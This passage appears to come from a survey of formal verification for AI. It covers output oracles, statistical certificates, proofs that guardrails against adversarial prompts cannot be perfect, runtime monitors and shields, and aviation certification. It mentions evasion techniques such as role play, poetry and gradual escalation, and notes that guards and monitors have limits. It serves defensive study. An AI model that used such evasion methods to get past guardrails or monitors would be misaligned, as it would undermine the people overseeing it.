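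Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to a larger model, but they certify a single claim from an explanation instead of the network's accuracy. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that respond when a name appears twice. Zhang and colleagues checked both on 60 sentences. One head behaved as described on all 60, and they certified that it did so throughout a very small box around each sentence. The other behaved as described on 36, and they certified it for only one. An explanation that holds for the tested sentences may therefore not hold for slightly different inputs. These proofs also cover only individual attention heads, which is still far from proving anything about what the model writes.

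### What is a harmful answer?

The most serious obstacle is the lack of a specification φ, which a verifier would need even if it could handle a trillion parameters. Nobody can write "harmful" or "false" as a formula the way engineers wrote the ACAS Xu properties in feet and radians. *Science of Safe AI* says that no single concise definition of safety exists and that the degree of harm depends on context.

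The context may not be in the text. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a request to show how people break the encryption systems that banks use. The request could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the same answer would serve all three. A specification based only on the prompt and the reply can't distinguish these cases.

Specifying which outputs are false is no easier. A complete specification would have to contain every fact a user might ask about, and nobody knows whether some statements, such as open conjectures in mathematics, are true.

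Researchers therefore replace the definition with an oracle, a program that passes or fails each complete reply. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses three. The privacy oracle fails a reply that contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the archives of the energy company Enron. The code oracle fails a reply that matches any of a list of known insecure patterns. The toxicity oracle fails a reply that a trained classifier scores at 0.5 or more.

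The privacy oracle is exact but narrow, so a reply that spells out "at" in place of the @ sign would pass. The toxicity oracle covers more, but it is a neural network with its own failure region. Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the oracle. They prove that a reply gets a low score from this classifier, but the reply could still be harmful.

### Bounding the chance of a bad reply

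Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so generation is a closed loop, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. If a model typically gives 80% probability to the token it picks, a particular reply of 32 tokens has a probability of about 0.0008, and one of 1,000 tokens about 10⁻⁹⁷. A computer therefore could not store enough long replies to cover much of the total probability.

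For short replies, BEAVER makes such a list and keeps track of what it leaves out. It starts with an empty reply. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished reply, runs the model once and creates a new reply for each possible next token. When a reply is complete, the oracle passes or fails it. If the replies passed so far have a total probability of 60% and those failed have 15%, the true chance of a pass is between 60% and 85%, because the remaining 25% is unresolved. This is branch and bound again, and the bounds hold whenever the user stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion resolves every reply above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

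They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each task. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counts as risky if the chance of a pass is certainly below 90%, and as safe if it is certainly 90% or more:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided |
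|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4) | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a program that sampled replies at random, because drawing the same reply again adds no information. Model size hardly mattered, since BEAVER only runs the model and does not have to bound its layers, but reply length mattered a great deal. Wadhwa and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens, or about two sentences. They also counted a prompt as safe even if up to one in ten replies to it would be bad, while a service with a million users might want fewer than one in a million.

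They also examined reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. People often judge these models by that reasoning. When the reasoning contained a code draft that passed the oracle, the answer was still certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the related question of how often a small transformer produces a particular token over a distribution of inputs, when the probability is too small to measure by plain sampling. It tests importance sampling and a method that fits a simple distribution to the network's internal values, then extrapolates to the values that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling.

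These methods, like the newer work on iterative unalignment, give estimates with no guaranteed limit on their error. BEAVER gives guaranteed bounds, but only for one prompt at a time.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

One can make claims about many prompts by returning to sampling and stating the distribution precisely. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that such statistical guarantees are the strongest attainable for deployed language models. They say that white-box verifiers are too imprecise at this scale and can't access the weights of proprietary models. Some failures are also inevitable among so many possible prompts, so a useful certificate has to give the model's failure rate.

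The procedure draws N independent prompts, has an oracle judge the replies, and computes a confidence interval from the number of passes. If half of 300 prompts pass, the 95% interval extends about six percentage points either way. Lumos is a programming language for describing the distribution from which the prompts are drawn. To test long conversations, the programmer builds a graph in which each node is a harmful question and lines connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph produces a conversation that moves naturally from one question to the next, and the model fails if it gives a harmful answer at any point.

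In one example, Qwen-VL, a model that reads both images and text, was asked for driving advice in scenes where a car turns right in the rain. The test established with high confidence that the model gives a safe response at most 10% of the time. Another test combined sampling with BEAVER and found with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under hostile prompts. Earlier certificates of this kind covered fairness, reading comprehension and an agent's choice of tools.

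These certificates establish that models fail, which takes few samples because the failures are common. Certifying good behaviour is much harder. By the 3/n rule, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million requires three million prompts without a failure, and an oracle that would catch any failure in the replies. Even then, an attacker can choose a prompt that the distribution almost never produces.

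Frequent updates are a further obstacle because a certificate applies only to the version of the system it was computed for. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives certificates for models that judge another model's replies. These certificates hold only if the other model's weights, decoding method, system prompt and distribution of prompts stay the same. A provider that edits the system prompt can change the distribution of replies without retraining the model, and would then have to recompute the certificate.

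A change in the questions can matter just as much. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), models answer only when their stated confidence exceeds a threshold. The thresholds were chosen on science exam questions to keep the error rate at or below 20%. On questions that invite common misconceptions, two of the five models were wrong on about half of the questions they answered.

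### The NIST announcement

Apart from the missing definition, the obstacles so far have been practical. Several recent papers argue that a guarantee is logically impossible. NIST, the US standards agency, announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* the month before. It builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if the axioms are rich enough for arithmetic and a program can list them.

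The proof uses a later version of Gödel's argument that concerns the length of computer programs:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. For a prompt x and a number n, take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
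3. Suppose that, for a large n, some proof of the statement existed for a forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found one, and output that prompt.
4. This search program has to store n, which takes about 20 bits when n is a million, plus a fixed set of instructions. It is therefore much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x, which contradicts the statement. So no such proof exists.

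This establishes that some true statements about forbidden prompts have no proof. But those statements are about the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the policy forbids the prompt or whether a guardrail would stop it. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow.

To see the gap, suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", and the guardrail searches for that word. The theorem applies because the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, yet the guardrail catches them all. The search program in step 3 must be able to recognize forbidden prompts, but according to the conclusion, guardrails lack that ability.

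Vassilev gives a second version for real models, whose prompts have a maximum length. A complete list of forbidden prompts would then be finite, so a program could in principle check any prompt against it. This is impractical because, with GPT-2's vocabulary, the number of possible prompts of a million tokens is about 1 followed by 4.7 million zeros.

Real policies concern meaning, not single words, and attackers can disguise their meaning in many ways. Vassilev lists poetry, role play, pictures made of letters, and conversations that escalate gradually. NIST's advice is to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The attacks Vassilev lists are good evidence for this advice, which would be sound even without the theorem.

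### What undecidability rules out

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, reach a narrower conclusion that does follow from their proof. They consider a guard, a program that reads each output and blocks or passes it. If a model can produce every finite text, an error-free guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text is forbidden. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on all false statements of arithmetic is not, nor is a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action. For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many errors, and one that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

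*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which has been neither proved nor disproved. Suppose an AI writes a program that tests the even numbers one by one and performs a forbidden action if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. If it is unsafe, running it for long enough will reveal that, but no run, however long, can show that it is safe.

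If a rule bans an action, a violation can therefore always be confirmed eventually, but compliance can't always be. Pérez-Acle shows that neither can be confirmed in general for the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, or for the rule that a program must eventually answer every request.

Amer and colleagues point out that a model with a maximum output length can't produce every text, so their theorem doesn't apply to it, and an error-free guard exists in principle. But that guard might be an impossibly long list, and no general algorithm can produce one from the length limit. They also show that for any policy and any distribution of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks harmless outputs as rarely as one likes, because its infinitely many mistakes can all fall on texts that almost never occur. This result doesn't cover an attacker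 who looks for such texts. A program that monitors every action instead of the text, and can stop any of them, can enforce a ban on named actions exactly.

A time limit also makes Pérez-Acle's rules decidable, but a checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them to the limit would. He tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficult cases are adversarial rather than typical. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for code from a model that might generate programs designed to evade the checker.

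*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that evaluating alignment is undecidable over unlimited inputs for an AI system able to carry out any computation. It bases this on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. It exempts properties of a program's structure, such as its size.

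But Rice's theorem rules out a general method for all programs, while an engineer needs a proof about one particular program. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, yet it is easy to prove that a program that prints one word and exits will stop, or that a language model limited to 1,000 tokens will finish its reply. The paper also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that some safe systems can't be proved safe within a given set of axioms. This matters much less if engineers can choose to build a system whose safety can be proved than if they must verify whatever system they are given.

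## Can guarantees be placed around a learned component instead of inside it?

When engineers can choose what to prove, they may verify the component between the network's output and the physical world rather than the network itself. This component could be a switch that hands a car over to a simpler controller, or a filter that blocks dangerous commands. The proof assumes nothing about the network's weights, so the network can be any size and retraining it does not invalidate the proof.

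### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a simplex architecture, a learned controller drives most of the time, and a monitor can hand control to a backup that is simple enough to verify. Zheng and colleagues include this arrangement in their design for vehicles that use large pretrained models. Those models help interpret the scene and plan but never control the vehicle directly.

For the braking car, the backup can be a short program that brakes at the full 8 m/s². Its failure region contains the states from which full braking cannot stop the car in time, so the boundary lies at a gap of v²/16, or 25 m at 20 m/s. Switching to the backup at exactly 25 m would be unsafe because the monitor checks the gap only at intervals, and the network could issue any command between checks.

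Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can accelerate at up to 4 m/s², and the measured gap may be wrong by up to 1 m. At worst, the network accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. From 20 m/s, the car covers 2.02 m in that time and reaches 20.4 m/s, at which it needs 26.01 m to stop. The true gap must therefore be at least 28.03 m at the first check. Allowing for the measurement error, the monitor has to hand over whenever the measured gap is below 29.03 m. The same calculation at any speed v gives a buffer of 0.15v + 1.03 metres:

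| Speed (m/s) | Backup's failure boundary (m) | Buffer (m) | Hand over below (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 2.53 | 8.78 |
| 20 | 25 | 4.03 | 29.03 |
| 30 | 56.25 | 5.53 | 61.78 |

The system thus switches to the backup when it comes within the buffer of the failure boundary. Where no formula for the boundary exists, engineers can compute the backup's backward reachable set and have the system switch before entering it. With a Hamilton-Jacobi value function V, the system switches when V falls below the buffer. If the computed V may be too high by some amount, the buffer has to grow by the same amount.

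A car that starts outside the switching boundary then never hits the obstacle. At every check, either the car has enough room for the network to do anything for another tenth of a second, or the backup takes over while it can still stop the car. This argument holds only if the brakes deliver 8 m/s², the obstacle stands still, the switch works and the measured gap is as accurate as claimed.

The measured gap is the weak point, because if it comes from a camera and a neural network, the proof again depends on an unverified network. The 30 m radar from the earlier braking example would avoid this, but it would limit the car to slightly more than 20 m/s, since the handover distance exceeds 30 m at higher speeds. This limit would apply even though a good camera network might recognize obstacles 200 m away.

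If the road may be damp and the backup can count on only 6 m/s² of braking, the handover at 20 m/s moves from a gap of 29 m to about 38 m, and the monitor will overrule the network in many situations that the network would have handled well. If control returns to the network as soon as the gap is large enough, the two controllers may alternate several times a second, so engineers usually require some extra room before handing control back.

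The backup also needs a safe state it can reach. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop as a car can, and even for a car, stopping suddenly in traffic has its own dangers.

### Blocking single commands

A shield checks each command before the vehicle carries it out. It predicts the result and lets the command through only if the vehicle can still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes a permitted command, often the one closest to the network's original command.

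Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 27.5 m and no measurement error. Holding that speed for a tenth of a second leaves 25.5 m, which is enough for full braking, so the shield allows it. Accelerating at 4 m/s² would leave 25.48 m when the car needs 26.01 m, so the shield blocks that command and could substitute an acceleration of just under 2 m/s². A simplex monitor would already have taken over at 28.03 m and braked hard. The shield interferes less, but it needs an accurate model of what every command does. The monitor needs only a limit on the worst the network can do before the next check.

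Looking one step ahead for a collision is not enough. A car doing 20 m/s with a gap of 3 m will not hit anything in the next tenth of a second, but no command can save it. The guarantee requires that every permitted command lead to a state in which at least one permitted command remains. An algorithm can find such states by elimination:

1. Start with every state that is not itself a failure.
2. Remove each state from which no command is certain to lead to a state still on the list.
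3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield keeps the vehicle safe if it starts in one of the remaining states. The list grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the Hamilton-Jacobi grids did, so engineers often compute the shield for a simplified model of the vehicle. That model must allow for everything the real vehicle can do.

In step 2, "certain" means certain under every behaviour that the environment model E allows, which can make a shield very restrictive. If E allows anyone on the pavement to step out at any moment, the shield may limit a car on a busy street to a crawl. Excluding this behaviour from E lets the car drive normally, but the guarantee then does not cover a pedestrian who does step out.

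### Noticing that conditions have changed

Switches and shields both rely on assumptions, such as that the road is dry. Engineers list the conditions a vehicle is designed for, called its operational design domain, and can add a monitor that detects when the vehicle is no longer in those conditions.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe how to train a failure monitor for TaxiNet, the Boeing network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. They run the aircraft in a simulator under many conditions and record when it strays, for example when it is more than 2.5 m off the line for more than ten time steps. A learning algorithm then tries to predict these failures from conditions the aircraft can measure. When the monitor predicts a failure, control passes to a more trustworthy controller, such as a human pilot.

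The suggested inputs to the monitor are the weather and the time of day, perhaps without the camera images and TaxiNet's own estimates, whose reliability is in doubt. The monitor also needs readings from a short, fixed period leading up to the present, because the aircraft may recover from an error caused by a small patch of skid marks, but a long stretch of them can take it off the runway.

Each period in the training data is labeled according to what happens some time later, and the length of that interval depends on how long the fallback needs to take over. If a pilot needs five seconds, a warning two seconds before the aircraft leaves the runway is too late. Sometimes identical readings precede both a safe run and a failure because they omit whatever made the difference. A monitor that relies on those readings alone cannot be right in both cases.

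The whole system is guaranteed to be safe only if the vehicle is safe throughout its domain, the monitor detects every departure from that domain in time, and the fallback is safe outside it. A monitor trained on simulated failures gives at best statistical evidence that it detects departures, and it cannot learn about a cause of failure that the simulator never samples.

False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 1% of the minutes when nothing is wrong, and the vehicle leaves its domain once in 100 hours. Those 100 hours contain 6,000 minutes, so the pilot gets about 60 false alarms for each real departure. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real departures.

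### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for general-purpose AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The world model and specification correspond to E and φ in the verification problem. The specification may limit the probability of harm instead of forbidding harm outright.

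One way to use these parts is to check an AI's proposals one at a time. For example, a large model might propose schedules for a country's power stations. The world model would predict the load on every line, the specification would forbid any load above a line's capacity, and the verifier would check each schedule before anyone carried it out. The AI's size would not matter, because the verifier examines the schedule, not the network that produced it. But the AI would sometimes have to abandon a good schedule because the verifier could not prove it safe in time.

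Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had already described a more ambitious version in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. In their plan, infrastructure would require a proof of safety at every stage. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not run without one.

### Can anyone model a human body?

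In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that researchers may at best get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. Dickson accepts that guaranteed safe AI resembles structural engineering, which uses mathematical models to estimate how much load a bridge can bear, but objects that its proponents hope for formal guarantees, which go far beyond such estimates.

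To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless in the virus scenario, a verifier would have to predict what it does in a human body, and nobody has a model of the body that could support such a proof. Predicting whether a message will persuade someone to commit violence would require a similar model of a person's mind.

Harm is also hard to specify because it depends on context. In one example from *Science of Safe AI*, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. An unsafe choice by one driver matters less than the same choice by every car in a fleet. A specification that ignored these differences would forbid too much or too little.

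One reply to Dickson is that the demand for a biological model is a straw man. A DNA synthesis machine could be safe in a much more modest sense, for instance if it made only sequences on an approved list. Engineers might well be able to prove that the machine's software and locks enforce this limit. But biologists would still have to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless, and the proof would not stop anyone from building a machine without the locks.

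In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro also responds that the slow adoption of formal methods so far is a poor guide to the future, because he expects much more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics within a decade. He accepts that the transition will be hard and that people may die. His main point is that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify existing ones.

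Placing guarantees around a learned component works well for machines that can do harm only through a few controllable actions, such as a drone that must unlock its motors before it flies. It works much less well for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what readers do with its answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts guaranteed safety among the promising lines of research, but says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. It names more limited targets for formal proof: code written by AI, the software around a model, and the measures that contain the model.

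### The UK programme in 2026

Dalrymple took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme called Safeguarded AI. In the second version of the programme's thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann (2026) observes that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but the ability to check it has not kept pace. The programme now aims to close this gap by using AI to make mathematical modelling and formal verification faster and more widely applicable. It is starting with software, but Ammann expects the same gap to become pressing in science, engineering and decision making.

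A 2026 cybersecurity call from the programme funds teams to build critical software components that are ready for real use and come with machine-checked proofs of their key properties. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the funded projects, Keystone, in which researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL are building software that runs language models for many customers at once. Queries from different customers often share a graphics processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another, or an attacker could shut down a service that businesses and governments depend on.

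Keystone's proofs will cover the server, not the model. Even a server that separated customers perfectly would deliver any harmful answer the model produced.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

The call's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a proof checker rejects faulty proofs, as Lean does for ScenicProver. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would therefore bring formal verification into the mainstream. Researchers had already verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler, but few engineers in industry used such methods, even for aircraft and medical devices, because the proofs were so laborious to write. The proof for the kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

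The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes, so it is a form of falsification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 small test programs that call the libraries, any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such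 inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have established this.

The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. Each program runs as a single thread and includes all the code it needs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established proof assistant, checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Either length is too much to review by hand, but the checker makes that unnecessary.

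People do have to review the assumptions. Keles points out that the models of the processor and of Linux are both large, and that a mistake in either could invalidate the proofs. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody needs to trust the compiler or model the programming language, but the results apply to only one kind of processor. Most servers and phones use other kinds, so the code they run is not the code that Claude verified. Some libraries also needed fixes before Claude could verify them, and for some targets Claude found no proof.

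The property is also narrow. A decompression library that returned the wrong file without crashing would satisfy it, and a library function that none of the 239 programs calls could still crash. Keles therefore wants people to name the property proved and the program it concerns instead of saying "formally verified software". This matters more now that AI produces such proofs in bulk. Researchers who spent years on a proof had a reputation to protect and took care to prove something worthwhile, but an AI can prove a trivial property just as easily.

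A case from April 2026 shows that an omitted assumption can hide bugs. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes fuzz tests on a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the verified code in 105 million runs. The tests found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow, a serious kind of memory error, in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified code ran on. The proofs were right about the code, but the program as a whole was still vulnerable. A proof about the complete compiled program, like those from Anthropic and Theorem, would have had to include the runtime.

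None of these results concerns learned behaviour. A network's weights are data that a program reads, and a proof that the program never crashes does not limit what the network outputs. The results matter here because switches, shields, monitors and the servers that run language models can all be ordinary software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda. It predicts that AI coding agents will make proofs practical for many parts of this infrastructure, but will not eliminate every risk.

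For physical systems, the software was rarely the hardest part of the argument. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on the testing library Hypothesis, describes separate gaps between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. AI-written proofs mainly narrow the gap between specification and implementation. For the braking car, Claude could probably prove within minutes that a program computes 0.15v + 1.03 correctly and switches when it should, but someone would still have to measure the brakes.

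## Do certification authorities accept formal proofs about learned components?

An authority approving the braking car's handover program would want the brake measurements as well as the proof, and a record that ties both to the car's requirements. In civil aviation, engineers keep that record according to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. They trace each requirement, such as "hand over when the measured gap falls below v²/16 + 0.15v + 1.03", to the lines of code that carry it out, and supply evidence, usually tests, that the code meets it. If they rely on a tool's output without checking it, they must also qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable enough for that use.

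Certification authorities require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Aviation's design assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

Certification authorities already accept formal proofs about ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, explains how to use formal methods as evidence. Learned components present a problem before anyone attempts a proof, because nobody can trace their requirements to their weights.

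### Full coverage from a single test

Certifiers worry about code that does something nobody asked for. Tracing code to requirements helps expose it, because any line that serves no requirement has to be explained or removed. Measuring test coverage also helps, because if tests written from the requirements never run some part of the program, that part may contain an unintended function.

Neither check works on a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every unit to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage. Running the small two-unit network from earlier at (0, 0) executes every addition and comparison in it, but the output of 0 doesn't show that the network fails in the strip on the right of the square. Tracing fails because engineers design how a network learns but not what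 it learns, as Khlaaf and Ryan point out in their guidance for autonomous vehicles, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*.

A proof that holds over a whole region could do part of what coverage used to do. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), Darren Cofer describes how engineers at his company, the aircraft electronics maker Collins Aerospace, used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

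### What Europe has written down

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in two concept papers. They add "learning assurance" to the usual process, meaning evidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in how a network learned. One objective is a quantified limit on how well the network generalizes to new data. Another requires engineers to show that the network's behaviour does not degrade when it is converted into the version on the aircraft, where the rounding problem would arise.

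Formal methods could support several of these objectives, but EASA has not decided how much weight to give a proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of networks among the emerging techniques still being explored as acceptable evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. An applicant can therefore submit a proof, but can't know in advance whether EASA will consider it sufficient.

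Industry is preparing such evidence anyway. In the talk *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière, also of Collins, presents a way to prove a bound on a network's error on unseen data. The usual bounds are statistical and hold only with some level of confidence.

The industry standard that should detail the process is late. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with supporting material to follow in mid-2027.

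The 2025 presentation describes objectives for developers to meet and does not mention formal methods. It treats safety in machine learning as performance above a threshold with an accepted level of error. Test statistics fit that description more easily than a proof that no failure exists, though a proof could be evidence that a particular objective is met.

EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. The draft standard has the same limits. These restrictions keep learned components out of the functions for which proof would matter most. By aviation's usual convention, a "major" failure, the kind associated with level C, may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The 3/n rule then requires 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 realistic simulators could complete in about four months. At level A, the same rule requires three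 billion hours, which makes testing impractical.

Cofer proposed a second route to certification, based on a network's simplicity instead of its low criticality. A small network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, could in principle be certified up to level A if engineers justified the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. They might use formal methods, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing. If they also round the inputs, as Bak and Tran did, they may be able to test every case. Five inputs with 100 levels each give ten billion combinations, which a computer running a million a second would finish in under three hours, and the engineers would not need to qualify a network verifier. The present European limits make no exception for small networks.

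### One application at a time

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. One of the first applications came from Collins, for a tool that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The tool uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose this function because the risk is low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the software is at level D.

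Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and procedure, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper". This is a precedent for certifying a neural network, but a weak one for accepting formal proof. The general question remains open in the United States too. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

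### How long will this bearing last?

The most detailed trial of formal methods with a regulator is a joint study by EASA and Collins, published in April 2023 and summarized in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. It examined a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, to help plan maintenance on the ground. The network takes sensor readings from several successive moments and returns a single number. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) offers the network as a test problem for verifiers, and it has been part of the yearly competition since 2022.

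Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property in the competition's version:

| Property | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Small changes in the readings around a test point change the estimate only a little | 2 to 16 readings change, by 5% to 40% |
| Monotonicity | The estimate moves in the right direction when the readings shift steadily one way | Shifts of 5% to 20% |
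| If-then | Readings within given ranges produce an estimate within an expected range | Several widths of range |

The changes are large compared with the one or two brightness steps common for photographs, but only a few readings change at once.

Engineers would like stability to hold for every possible input. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) made the problem manageable in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* by replacing each global requirement with local ones around the points of the test dataset. They wrote these as linear constraints for a network verifier and combined over-approximation with falsification in simulation to settle more cases.

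They report that the approach works on this network but leave to future work how closely the local properties approximate the global one.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help show a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives, but that the tools need further development, especially for models with many inputs. Statistical methods supported the proofs and helped to assess the quality of the data.

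Accuracy still had to be tested, because a network's estimate can be stable but wrong. Engineers can find such an error only by checking estimates against records of bearings that wore out. They also have to show that those records represent the bearings, aircraft and flights on which the network will be used.

### Hazards that nobody knows about yet

The car industry uses ISO 26262 for malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from performance limits or an incomplete specification, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. If a detector misses a cyclist in front of a low sun, ISO 21448 applies because nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

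ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from the unknown ones is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. It covers their safety requirements and data, the argument that they are safe enough, and monitoring after release.

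Neither standard requires a formal proof about a network. Bensalem and colleagues criticize standards more generally for offering only high-level principles and leaving the concrete methods to interpretation. That leaves room for proof, which can remove one sort of unknown, namely failures at untested combinations of conditions that engineers have already listed, such as speed, gap and light level.

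The other sort of unknown is a condition that nobody thought to include, like the painted strip that caused TaxiNet to steer off the runway. A proof can't reveal such a condition, but driving on real roads can, and it also gives some idea of how many are left. If test cars cover a million miles under representative conditions without meeting a new hazard, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of about three per million miles on the rate of new hazards. Proof has probably had so little influence on practice under ISO 21448 because unlisted conditions are the main concern there.

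### One row in the argument

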